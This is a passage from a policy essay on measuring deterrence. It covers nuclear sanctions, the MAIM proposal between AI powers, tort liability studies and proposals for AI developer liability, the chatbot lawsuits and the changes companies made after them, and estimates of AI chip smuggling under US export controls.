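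Several other things changed in the same decade. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and the main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group a few years later. Fuhrmann suspects that the treaty caused some of the effect Miller credits to the American laws. Andrew Coe stresses that the Soviet Union also wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and worked with Washington to do it. Bell et al. (2023) list many other American efforts, such as persuading West Germany and Sweden to give up their programmes and gaining influence over countries' civilian reactors.

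Miller has a good answer to the objection about the exporters' group. The group's controls apply to every buyer, and the Soviet Union was a member, so the controls should have discouraged friends and rivals of the United States alike. Yet no country firmly aligned with Washington has started a programme since the late 1970s, while several others have. This comparison uses the difference-in-differences method from the death penalty research.

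Miller's answer on the treaty is weaker. Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976, when the treaty was in force but the American laws were not. But South Korea and South Africa had not ratified the treaty when they started, so their programmes are little evidence of how it affects members. Miller finds that ratifying the treaty and depending on the United States each make a country less likely to pursue a bomb, and accepts that the treaty's effect is hard to determine.

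The historian Jayita Sarkar objects that Washington often made exceptions. It tolerated Pakistan's nuclear programme while it needed Pakistani help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan, and President Carter allowed nuclear fuel shipments to India. Governments that noticed these exceptions had reason to doubt the threat. Miller replies that enforcement was uneven but still much more common than before 1964.

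The largest gap concerns motives, because Miller mostly infers what governments feared from what they did. Julia Macdonald points out that Taiwan may have believed earlier American threats and continued its programme anyway, either because it expected to hide the work or because it feared that Washington would abandon it regardless. Miller agrees that more documents from the governments would help.

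Sanctions can also stop programmes for reasons that have little to do with fear. Jacob (2023) studied Iraq, Taiwan, Libya and Iran and found that sanctions sometimes helped to end a programme by limiting its resources, which is denial. Non-proliferation rules also help by providing information. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* argues that the treaty worked in North Korea's case because inspectors exposed the violations and other governments could respond, even though North Korea later left the treaty and built a bomb.

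### Threats that nobody had to carry out

Researchers can recover some of the missing cases by counting threats as well as sanctions. In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), the political scientist Daniel Drezner found that countries facing American economic pressure conceded more when the dispute ended at the threat stage than when it went on to sanctions. Counting threats still leaves out governments that gave up an idea before anyone threatened them, so the sample is larger but still selected.

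To judge BIS's threat of import restrictions against countries that tolerate chip smuggling, an evaluator should list every government BIS warned and what each did next. A list of the restrictions BIS imposed would cover only the governments that refused to cooperate.

A threat also fails if the other side expects to be punished whether or not it complies. Miller makes this argument in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019). Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, but severe sanctions stayed in place. Libya gave up its programme, and eight years later the United States backed the air campaign that overthrew its government. In 2018 the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran despite evidence that Iran was complying with its nuclear agreement.

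In Becker's terms, a government compares its gain from building a bomb with the *extra* punishment it expects for building one. Suppose a bomb is worth 30 to a government and sanctions would cost it 100. If it expects a 60% chance of sanctions when it builds and none when it doesn't, building adds 60 to its expected loss, so it doesn't build. If it expects the same 60% chance when it builds but a 40% chance even when it doesn't, building adds only 20, so it builds.

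The November chip rule may have this weakness. Sellers now need a licence for most sales to Singapore and Malaysia, however well the two governments police their own traders, so BIS has less left to threaten those governments with. Offering to lift the requirement if they police traders well would restore some of their incentive to do so.

Having a lot to lose can make a country easier to deter. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, finds that countries with nuclear power programmes have not been significantly more likely to pursue weapons, although reactors give them some of the means to make them. Miller argues that a power programme makes sanctions more costly and attracts the attention of foreign intelligence agencies, which raises the chance of detection. A data-centre operator that depends on American chips and sells to American customers is in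 a similar position, since it is easier to watch than a small trader and has more business to lose.

### When the selection argument becomes an excuse

Anyone can use the selection argument to defend a policy that doesn't work. Only one of the ten governments that started a programme stopped. If 30 others held back out of fear, the threat was a great success, but if only those ten ever wanted a bomb, it deterred nobody. The visible record is the same in both cases, so the claim that the failures are just the determined governments is as hard to refute as the appeal to a sufficiently motivated attacker that Herley complained about in computer security.

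However, the argument makes predictions, some of them about cases we can see. If the threat deters, fewer countries should start programmes once it becomes credible, and the drop should be concentrated among those with the most to lose. Sanctions should work better on governments that did not expect them. If Washington openly exempts a country, similar countries should become bolder. A policy that simply fails would produce none of these patterns.

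Suppose that in the decade before a threat, eight dependent countries and four independent ones started nuclear weapons programmes. Supporters predict that about one dependent country and four independent ones will do so in the next decade. Critics who think interest in nuclear weapons is fading everywhere predict about four and two. If one dependent country and four independent ones then start programmes, that result is about 11 times as likely under the supporters' prediction as under the critics'. This calculation treats the starts as random events, as in the accident example. The result is good evidence from only five programmes, provided both sides made their predictions in advance.

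For chip controls, the corresponding prediction is that prosecution, if it deters, should push out established distributors with American suppliers and local reputations, leaving mostly shell companies with little to lose. If established distributors still make up the same share of offenders, the remaining cases can't be excused as the work of only the most determined smugglers. Randomly chosen audits would give the fairest comparison, because established firms may be better at hiding offences. Archives and testimony can add evidence that someone planned an offence and dropped it.

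### Deterrence between AI powers

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A government that tried to dominate the world through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, in the extreme, strikes on data centres. Because the deterrent is the prospect of failure, it works only on a government that expects the sabotage to succeed. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied that the proposal is too vague about what would trigger an attack, and that the trigger could come too late. Analysts at the RAND Corporation questioned the paper's comparison of MAIM with nuclear deterrence.

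As with the licensing rule, ten years without an attack on an AI project would be little evidence of whether the threat worked. If a government bid for dominance and its rivals' sabotage failed, supporters could say that only the most determined government would have tried. Very few states could make such a bid, so nobody could repeat Miller's comparison of dependent and independent countries. Researchers would have to look at what governments do short of a bid. If the threat deters, researchers should see governments holding back their largest projects or letting rivals inspect them. If governments instead move data centres underground and hide their training runs, they believe the threat but it hasn't deterred them.

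The 1914 crisis also shows how such a threat can fail when both governments would rather avoid war. Germany's chancellor did not want to fight Britain, and an earlier and clearer British warning might have restrained him. The warning came when Austria was already committed, and Berlin still hoped that Britain would stay out. Governments that have not agreed on which AI projects would provoke sabotage could misread one another in the same way.

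## Natural experiments with liability law

Liability law offers better evidence about deterrence than threats between governments do, because American states have rewritten their rules on lawsuits many times since the 1970s. When one state changed its law, others kept theirs, so researchers can compare them. Most of the evidence suggests that liability makes drivers, doctors and manufacturers somewhat more careful. This evidence is a weaker guide to disasters that would cost more than the responsible company is worth.

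### Harms a firm cannot pay for

A firm that pays for every accident it causes should keep spending on prevention until another dollar of care would save less than a dollar of harm. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, puts this in a model. The best level of care is the one that minimises

x + p(x) × L

where x is the cost of care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care, and L the loss if it happens. A firm that must pay L in full will choose this level. But courts can't collect more than a firm has, so a firm whose assets, A, are smaller than L minimises x + p(x) × A instead. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof.

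Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has an AI system that could cause $1 trillion of harm, and extra safety work would cut the chance of this from 1% to 0.5%. The work prevents an expected 0.005 × $1 trillion, or $5 billion, of harm. It saves the developer only 0.005 × $10 billion, or $50 million, so the developer will refuse to do it if it costs more than $50 million, a hundredth of the expected harm it prevents. Shavell finds that under strict liability, firms with fewer assets take less care, and firms with little enough to lose take none. Such firms also take on too many risky projects.

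The problem is milder under negligence, where a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Suppose the safety work costs $80 million and a court would expect a reasonable developer to do it. Under strict liability, the work reduces the developer's expected liability by only $50 million, so the developer doesn't do it. Under negligence, a developer that does the work owes nothing even if the disaster happens. The work then removes the developer's entire 1% chance of losing $10 billion, an expected loss of $100 million, so the developer does it. This depends on the court knowing which precautions a careful developer would have taken.

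Firms can also escape liability because nobody sues them. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, counts this among the main reasons for preferring regulation to liability. Victims may be unable to trace the harm to its source, as when someone loses their savings to a fraudulent email and never learns which AI model wrote it. Other harms take so long to appear that the evidence is gone or the firm has closed before anyone can sue.

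In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish defendants who never come to court from defendants who can't pay. These two problems need different remedies. The developer in the earlier example skipped its tests because victims recovered only a quarter of their losses. If courts multiplied damages by four, it would expect to pay for all the harm and would run the tests. Multiplying damages adds no deterrence in the case of the trillion-dollar disaster, because the developer can't pay even the original award.

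Regulators are also limited, because they know less about the risks than the firms do. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, concludes that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on either alone.

### Car insurance and traffic deaths

In most American states, people hurt in a crash can sue the driver whose carelessness caused it. By 1975, 16 states had adopted no-fault laws, under which each driver's own insurer pays. Most of these states also stopped injured people from suing unless their losses or injuries passed a threshold. If liability deters careless driving, deaths should have risen in those states.

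Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, studied all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. States that limited lawsuits had usually made insurance compulsory at the same time, so a before-and-after comparison would mix the effects of the two changes. Cohen and Dehejia therefore compared these no-fault states with states that had compulsory insurance but ordinary liability. They estimate that limiting lawsuits raised traffic deaths by about 6%, or 2,400 to 3,200 deaths a year nationwide. Deaths also rose more where the threshold for suing was higher, as expected if liability deters careless driving. When they used only the years close to each change in the law, the estimate was smaller and could have been due to chance, though that test had far less data.

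They also found that insurance itself made drivers less careful, an effect economists call moral hazard. Compulsory insurance cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from about 13%. Deaths rose by about 2% for each one-point fall, because insured drivers have less to lose from a crash. The total effect of compulsory insurance on deaths was unclear, possibly because people who kept driving uninsured, now illegally, drove more carefully. *On the Road Again*, a study of 1982 to 2006, found more deaths where states raised the minimum cover drivers must buy.

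Researchers have disagreed about the effects of no-fault car insurance laws since 1980, when Elizabeth Landes estimated that strict ones raised traffic deaths by more than 10%. Zador and Lund repeated the analysis with data from more years and got the opposite result, and other teams found no effect. Cohen and Dehejia attribute the conflicting results to a failure to separate the effects of no-fault from those of compulsory insurance. Most later studies found an increase in deaths, as Landes did. For instance, *The Incentive Effects of No Fault Automobile Insurance* links the laws to more deaths, using data from every state from 1982 to 1994 and accounting for the possibility that states with unusual accident rates chose these laws.

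Drivers already have a strong reason to be careful, since they may die in a crash. Even so, the threat of a lawsuit appears to make them more careful.

### Damage caps and medical care

Many states cap what injured patients can receive for pain and suffering. In *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, Zabinski and Black compared five states that adopted caps from 2003 to 2005 with states that did not, using the difference-in-differences method from the death penalty research. They measured patient safety by using a standard set of federal indicators to count adverse events in hospitals. Safety fell in the states with caps relative to the others, according to the abstract reproduced in Public Citizen's *The relationship between medical-malpractice caps, patient safety, and tort law's ability*. The summary of the published version is more cautious and refers to certain non-fatal events.

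Frakes and Jena also used measures based on the federal indicators, but found no decline in the quality of care after caps. They found some improvement where states began to hold doctors to a higher standard of care. Insurance may be one reason caps had little or no effect. Most doctors' premiums don't depend on their own record, so a cap on awards changes little for the individual doctor. Hospitals often insure themselves and have more at stake.

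Currie and MacLeod (2006), in *First Do No Harm*, used American birth records from 1989 to 2001 to study two liability reforms. Damage caps reduce what a careless doctor may have to pay, while reforms of the "deep pockets" rule can increase it. Under the old rule, a patient could collect the whole award from the richest defendant, often the hospital, even if the doctor was mainly at fault. After the reform, each defendant pays its own share, so the doctor has more to lose. Complications of labour and caesarean sections became less common after the deep-pockets reforms and more common after caps.

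Currie and MacLeod's evidence suggests that the threat of a lawsuit discouraged some unnecessary and risky caesareans. This is hard to reconcile with the view that liability mainly causes excessive caution. Doctors often explain caesareans as protection against lawsuits, but if that were the main cause, caps on damages should have reduced the number, and they did not. Many AI products have one rich defendant, the company that built the model, and several poorer ones that adapt and sell it. A rule that lets victims collect full damages from the developer makes compensation more likely, but it could leave the sellers with little reason to be careful.

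### What Schwartz found

In *Reality in the Economic Analysis of Tort Law*, Schwartz (1994) reviewed the evidence on most kinds of injury lawsuit. He distinguished a strong claim, that people respond to liability as fully as economists' models predict, from a moderate one, that they respond to some worthwhile degree. He rejected the strong claim because negligence remained common in every area he examined. For example, a review of 31,000 patient records from New York hospitals found that about one patient in a hundred was injured by negligence.

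A Harvard team that reviewed New York medical records estimated that malpractice law had cut negligent injuries by about 30%. Another researcher estimated that a 1908 law making railroads more liable to their workers saved up to 32,000 lives over 72 years. When Quebec abolished injury lawsuits between drivers, fatal accidents rose by 7% on Marc Gaudry's estimate and about 10% on another. Gaudry attributed the rise more to new insurance pricing, under which teenagers no longer paid extra, than to the loss of lawsuits.

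The evidence on manufacturers, which matters most for AI, is also the weakest, because much of it consists of what companies told interviewers. In a 1987 survey of 232 large corporations, about 32% said that liability had led them to improve a product's safety design. The summary of a RAND study of nine large manufacturers was favorable to liability, but Schwartz noticed that only one of the nine seemed to have made its designs much safer because of it. In another survey, sent to 2,000 chief executives and answered by about 270, 36% of firms said lawsuits had led them to drop product lines. Business groups seem to have wanted this survey because the earlier one had found too little harm from liability.

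When liability leads a company to drop a product, deterrence may have succeeded or failed. Some of the withdrawn products were dangerous. But the maker of Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy, withdrew it because of legal costs even though it had won almost every case. An evaluator would have to check whether each cancelled AI release was unsafe before counting it as evidence that liability works.

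Schwartz found the clearest responses where the law required something specific, such as counting surgical instruments before closing a patient. Most research since 1994 fits his moderate claim, but researchers still disagree enough that a reviewer for the law journal Jotwell called the overall answer "maddeningly inconclusive".

### Making developers pay for near misses

These studies all concern harms that happen often and that insurers or firms can usually pay for. The law professor Gabriel Weil wants to extend liability to disasters nobody could pay for. According to a talk announcement from Harvard College (2026), his plan combines strict liability, compulsory insurance that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for risks that no insurer can cover.

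The argument for strict liability is that careful developers can still cause enormous harm. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, where the person responsible pays even after taking reasonable precautions. Under negligence law, a court asks only whether the developer skipped a known precaution. If nobody yet knows how to make a system safe, a developer could follow every accepted practice, release it anyway and owe nothing for the harm it causes.

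If the law required the $10 billion developer to carry $90 billion of insurance, halving the risk of the trillion-dollar disaster would save the developer and its insurer $500 million between them, instead of $50 million. The developer would respond to the larger figure only if the insurer could check its safety work and lower the premium. Otherwise, the policy would probably make the developer less careful about any accident it covers, as insurance did for drivers. Regulators could instead ban firms with too few assets from the activity, one of the remedies that Shavell (2005) analysed. Requiring $1 trillion in assets would exclude all but a handful of the world's largest companies.

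Punitive damages are the most original part. Since nobody can collect after the disaster, courts would charge the developer for the risk when a smaller accident reveals it. Suppose a careless release carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, an expected harm of $10 million, and a 1 in 100 chance of a related minor accident costing $5 million. If the court awards $1 billion in punitive damages for the minor accident, the developer expects to pay 0.01 × $1 billion, or $10 million, which is the full expected harm of the disaster. Without the award, the developer would count the disaster as an expected loss of only $100,000.

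The plan fails if the disaster is too likely relative to the minor accident. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 1,000, the award would have to be $100 billion, ten times what the developer has. For the plan to work on a firm that owns a hundredth of what the disaster would cost, the minor accident must be at least 100 times as likely as the disaster. Weil accepts the general point, writing in an online comment that the framework would not work well if developers expect such warning shots to be rare.

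Developers could also learn to prevent small accidents without reducing the risk of a disaster. Weil concedes this in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He answers that courts should give most weight to how closely the two risks are correlated. The award should be small if a simple filter could prevent the accident without making a disaster less likely, and large if the only way to prevent the accident is to make the model safer in general. Judges and juries would need to estimate this correlation as well as the chance of a disaster, and AI researchers disagree about both.

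Existing American law is another obstacle. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. The Supreme Court also said in 2003 that few awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the example is 200 times the compensation.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see a smaller role for lawsuits, as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability addresses the central problem directly, since developers impose risks on people who have no say in them. Shavell's work supports Weil on how little regulators know, but Shavell also thinks liability works worst when a firm can't pay for the harm it causes, as could happen if an AI developer caused a disaster.

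### What chatbot developers changed

Parents began suing chatbot companies in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI. Developers announced a series of changes over that year, often within days of a lawsuit or a news story.

| What happened | What the company then did |
|---|---|
| 22 October 2024: Garcia sues Character.AI | The same day, Character.AI announces suicide-prevention pop-ups and tighter limits for minors |
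| 9 December 2024: two Texas families sue Character.AI | Three days later, it announces a separate model for teenagers |
| 14 August 2025: Reuters reports that Meta's internal rules let chatbots flirt with children | Meta removes the passages, and later that month limits what its chatbots discuss with teenagers |
| 26 August 2025: the Raines sue OpenAI | OpenAI announces parental controls a week later and launches them on 29 September |
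| September and October 2025: US regulators question seven companies, California passes a chatbot law, and senators propose banning AI companions for minors | Character.AI says on 29 October that it will end open-ended chat for under-18s |

The timing strongly suggests that outside pressure had some effect. But Character.AI must have begun work on its first changes before Garcia filed her suit, because no company designs and tests a safety feature in a day. The suits may have sped up changes that were already planned, as suits against car makers often did in Schwartz's review.

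Credit for the changes is harder to divide. Meta was not a defendant in any of these suits and still changed its chatbots after a news report, so publicity alone can be enough. Character.AI cited news reports and questions from regulators when it closed open-ended chat to minors. But the suits had produced much of the news, and the Raines' case helped to produce a law named after their son. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) describes OpenAI's part in negotiating that law. Without the suit there might have been less publicity and no such law, so giving each a separate share of the credit would treat linked events as independent causes.

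Companies sometimes disclose that liability changed their behavior. In 1993 a jury awarded $78 million against Domino's over a crash involving one of its delivery drivers. The company then dropped its promise to deliver within 30 minutes and acknowledged that the verdict had influenced the decision. Internal documents released in lawsuits could provide similar evidence about chatbots.

The suits have continued. Washenko (2026), in *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI*, reported one in June, and the plaintiffs' lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. These suits don't show that the changes failed, because people may sue over events that happened before a change, and a well-known case makes others more likely to sue. Researchers would need to measure how often chatbots give dangerous answers, which they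 could do by sending the same test conversations to each new version.

The subject of a suit can be more informative than the number of suits. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a couple's allegation that the chatbot drew up a schedule for their daughter to come off her seizure medicine. Parental controls don't protect adults from bad medical advice. If developers mostly fix the harms that people have already sued over, liability is working as Schwartz described for hospitals, and it will do little to prevent a kind of disaster that has never happened.

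### State laws and the European withdrawal

American states are now passing AI laws at different times, which looks like the situation that made the car insurance studies possible. But so far the main laws on the largest models differ too little on liability to support similar studies. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that California's legislators removed liability provisions from their AI safety law before passing it. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the California, New York and Illinois laws are all built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Comparing these states could reveal something about reporting, but very little about liability.

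Even if a state did adopt strict liability for AI developers, comparing it with other states would be a poor test of the law. A driver in Michigan drives under Michigan's law, but a developer sells the same model in every state and will probably build it to suit the strictest state's law. If Michigan adopted strict liability and Ohio didn't, Ohio would then get the safer model too, and a researcher comparing the two states would find no effect.

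There would also be too few deaths to detect an effect. An average state has about 1,000 traffic deaths a year, so a 6% rise means 60 more deaths, roughly twice the usual random variation. Cohen and Dehejia needed 29 years of data from the whole country to detect that rise with any confidence. If a state had 20 deaths a year linked to chatbots, a 6% change would be about one death, against random variation of four or five.

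Local users of AI are better subjects, since a hospital, landlord or school must follow its own state's law. Some states have considered or passed safe harbours, which protect a company from some lawsuits or penalties if it follows a recognised standard. Texas's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, includes one, although only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. An older safe harbour, Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018, gives companies with a recognised cybersecurity programme a defence in lawsuits over data breaches. Researchers could check whether Ohio companies adopted such programmes more often than companies in neighbouring states, and then whether they had fewer breaches. If a state gave hospitals the same kind of protection for using AI, researchers could compare their rate of AI-related errors with that of similar hospitals in neighbouring states.

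Researchers would still have to ask why the state acted when it did. Legislators often respond to a scandal, so new laws, such as the fines on paper mills, tend to follow bad years. Cohen and Dehejia checked for this by testing whether earlier changes in deaths predicted which states would change their laws.

A national liability law could end the experiment before it produces results, because it would apply in every state at once and leave no American comparison group. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI, to give them more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has drafted a bill to make suing developers easier.

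The European Commission's withdrawal of its AI Liability Directive, announced in February 2025, is an even weaker experiment. The 2022 proposal would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a developer's fault had caused a victim's harm. It never became law, so the withdrawal changed only what companies expected, and in all 27 member states on the same day. Researchers could look for a jump in AI companies' share prices or a fall in the price of liability insurance after the announcement, but those prices respond to so much other news that only a large effect would stand out.

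Late adoption of the new EU Product Liability Directive by some member states is a more promising natural experiment. Where a government misses the deadline of 9 December 2026, courts will generally keep applying the old national law to disputes between private parties for a while. Large developers will ignore the difference, because they sell across Europe, but a small software company that sells only in Austria may not. Researchers could compare how quickly such companies fix reported faults in countries that missed the deadline and in countries that met it.

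## Trade, production and prosecution records on AI chip export controls

American export controls on advanced AI chips date from October 2022, so they have left a longer record than the new AI liability laws, in customs figures, factory output, satellite photographs and court files. People who argue about whether the controls work are usually arguing about one of three claims:

- China has less computing power than it would have had without the controls.
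- Smugglers and middlemen hold back because they fear the penalties.
- The controls did not push China into making its own chips sooner.

Each claim has its own counterfactual, and the same fact can support one claim and undermine another. For instance, heavy smuggling is evidence against deterrence, but it also suggests that the controls limit supply, because smugglers only have customers if legal chips are scarce.

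Most of the figures below are in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s (Nvidia's leading chip of 2022) that could do as many calculations per second as a given stock of chips.

### How much computing power China is missing

Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips, runs one of the country's biggest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, and expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. They used satellite images and public documents in their analysis for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power.

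Huawei's Horinger site holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents and can supply its computers with 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Colossus 2 has about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Horinger has 18% of Colossus 2's power but only 7% of its computing capacity, so Colossus 2 gets about two and a half times as much computing per megawatt. China has plenty of energy, and Cottier and Bye blame the export controls for the weakness of Huawei's chips.

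This comparison assumes that without the controls, a Chinese company would have built something like Colossus 2. Huawei would probably have filled its own data centre with its own chips even without the controls, so Horinger is better evidence of how far Huawei trails Nvidia than of what other Chinese companies are missing.

National totals are a better guide. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The proportions in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, imply that China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of 22 million worldwide. Roughly 1.2 million of China's total were imported legally or made there, and the rest were smuggled.

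The cost of the controls to China depends on the share it would have had without them.

| China's share of world computing power without controls | China's stock without controls | Shortfall caused by the controls |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 million | 0.3 million |
| 20% | 4.4 million | 2.5 million |
| 30% | 6.6 million | 4.7 million |

Nobody knows which row is right. If smuggling was at the top of Epoch AI's range, China already had nearly 13% of the world total, and there was no shortfall like the one in the first row.

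Chinese spending gives a rough idea of the demand that the export limits left unmet. Between 2024 and April 2025, Chinese buyers imported almost $18 billion of Nvidia's H20, a chip weakened to comply with earlier limits. They got the equivalent of about 220,000 H100s. At $25,000 each, the price implied by one of the smuggling cases Epoch AI lists, the same money would have bought 720,000 H100s. On that basis, the limits left these buyers with about 500,000 fewer H100-equivalents, or a quarter of China's stock. This assumes that Nvidia had that many H100s to spare. It also overstates the loss for companies that mainly run finished models, because memory matters more for that work and the H20 has plenty.

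The main weakness of all these totals is that they may miss some Chinese chips. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower limits because so little about the clusters is public. Epoch AI also leaves out computers that Chinese companies rent outside China, a practice the rules generally allowed until November 2026.

Chinese companies could buy chips abroad as well as rent them. Reuters reports that BIS created an opening for their overseas subsidiaries in May 2025, when it said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, says these subsidiaries could buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence and did so "very likely at scale". BIS closed the opening a year later, but its guidance did not require data centres to stop using the chips. Records that omit rented chips or chips bought abroad make China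 appear to have less computing power than it does.

### The narrowing gap between models

In late 2026 the best Chinese AI models were some months behind the best American ones. Critics see so small a gap as a failure of the export controls, which were meant to hold Chinese developers back. Some add that the scarcity of chips made those developers more inventive. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) describes a shift towards models that need less computing power, with Chinese chips already running some popular ones.

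Supporters can reply that the gap in months is a poor measure of the gap in computing power. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed to train a model of a given quality by two-thirds every year. A developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power can then match the leader's current model in about 2.1 years. If the requirement falls by nine-tenths a year instead, the same developer needs only one year. The gap in time roughly halves although the gap in computing power is unchanged. The time gap shrinks further if the follower can copy methods the leader has published.

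Computing power also limits how many people can use a model at once, which comparisons of the best models don't measure. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. Their low revenue may have other causes, such as lower prices.

Who is right depends on what the controls are for. If Washington mainly wants to limit how much AI work China can do, the gap between the two countries' best models is nearly irrelevant. If it wants to keep a dangerous ability out of Chinese hands, a delay of a few months achieves little. BIS says the November rule is meant to hinder the *training* of advanced models, so critics can fairly cite the gap as evidence against it.

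Judging the controls still requires a counterfactual. A six-month gap is evidence that they worked only if the gap would have been smaller without them, and neither supporters nor critics can observe how China would have done with free access to Nvidia's chips.

### How much smugglers bring in

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought AI chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. It gives a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. At the upper end, most of China's AI computing power would come from smuggled chips.

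The estimate starts from twelve alleged cases in indictments and news reports, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nearly 90% of the total. In one, the US Justice Department charged employees of the American server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. In the other, Bloomberg reported that the Malaysian data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, seemed to hold tens of thousands fewer chips than the company had imported. Most of the allegations were unproven when Epoch AI published its study in April 2026, and its model includes the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China. If the Supermicro allegation is right and all the chips reached China, that scheme moved more computing power (141,000 H100-equivalents) than Horinger now holds.

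Epoch AI then has to guess how much smuggling nobody has noticed. Suppose 140,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China. If journalists and officials spot a quarter of all smuggled chips, the true total is 560,000. If they spot a tenth, it is 1.4 million, and if they spot 60%, it is about 230,000. Epoch AI's central guess is a quarter, partly because studies suggest that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. Nobody has measured the rate for chips. (Epoch AI's text gives the plausible range as 10% to 80%, and a footnote gives 10% to 60%.)

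A second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. Its central estimate is about 700,000 chips, compared with 530,000 for the method based on cases. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but sales per dealer are very uncertain, with a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips a year.

Other researchers have reached similar totals, though not independently. The think tank CNAS estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024 (*New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China*, 2025). An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk projected the CNAS figure into 2025 and got a running total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also based its dealer calculation on the CNAS model, so if CNAS misjudged the dealers, all three estimates are off.

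Customs records can show signs of smuggling without relying on dealers or prosecutors. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in server exports to China. Epoch AI calls the $3.2 billion difference consistent with smuggling, though some of it has innocent explanations. Customs offices often record imports by where the goods were made, so a server assembled in Malaysia and sold through a third country can appear in Chinese figures as an import from Malaysia and in Malaysian figures as an export to the third country. Evaluators could estimate this effect by measuring the same gap for ordinary electronics that nobody needs to smuggle.

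### Whether the penalties deter

Smuggling has grown sharply under the controls, so the penalties did not deter everyone. CNAS (2023) guessed that only hundreds of controlled chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would reach China in 2023. Epoch AI's central estimates of smuggled computing power are 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025.

The penalties may still have deterred some people despite this growth. Washington tightened the limits in October 2023 and again in April 2025. Each change raised the profit from smuggling, which is the gain g in Becker's inequality, so some people whom the old risk had deterred found smuggling worthwhile. Measuring the penalties' effect would require comparing this growth with what would have happened under the same limits and weaker penalties, and nobody has data on that.

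Black-market prices give some indication of how smugglers judge the risk. Epoch AI's cases include one broker who resold about $50 million worth of hardware for $103 million, and another who resold $180 million worth for $230 million. The maximum fine BIS can impose is twice the value of the goods. For every $100 of hardware, the second broker gained about $28 and risked a fine of up to $200, so the deal made sense only if the broker thought the chance of paying that fine was below 14%. The first broker gained $106 per $100 and could have accepted a chance of up to 53%. These are upper limits, because both brokers also had costs to cover and an American prosecutor could seek a prison sentence. The second broker's narrower margin suggests that at least one large dealer thought the risk was small, or thought that an American fine could not be enforced against a dealer in China, where selling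 controlled chips is legal.

The type of offender is also evidence of whether prosecution deters, since effective prosecution should leave mostly shell companies in the trade. Epoch AI's two largest cases, if the allegations are true, involve employees of a well-known American manufacturer and a cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware. This suggests that the threat of prosecution was weak in 2024 and 2025, at least for the people involved. Offences committed after the Supermicro indictment will be a better test, because earlier offenders had seen no prosecution on that scale.

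### What a rise in prosecutions means

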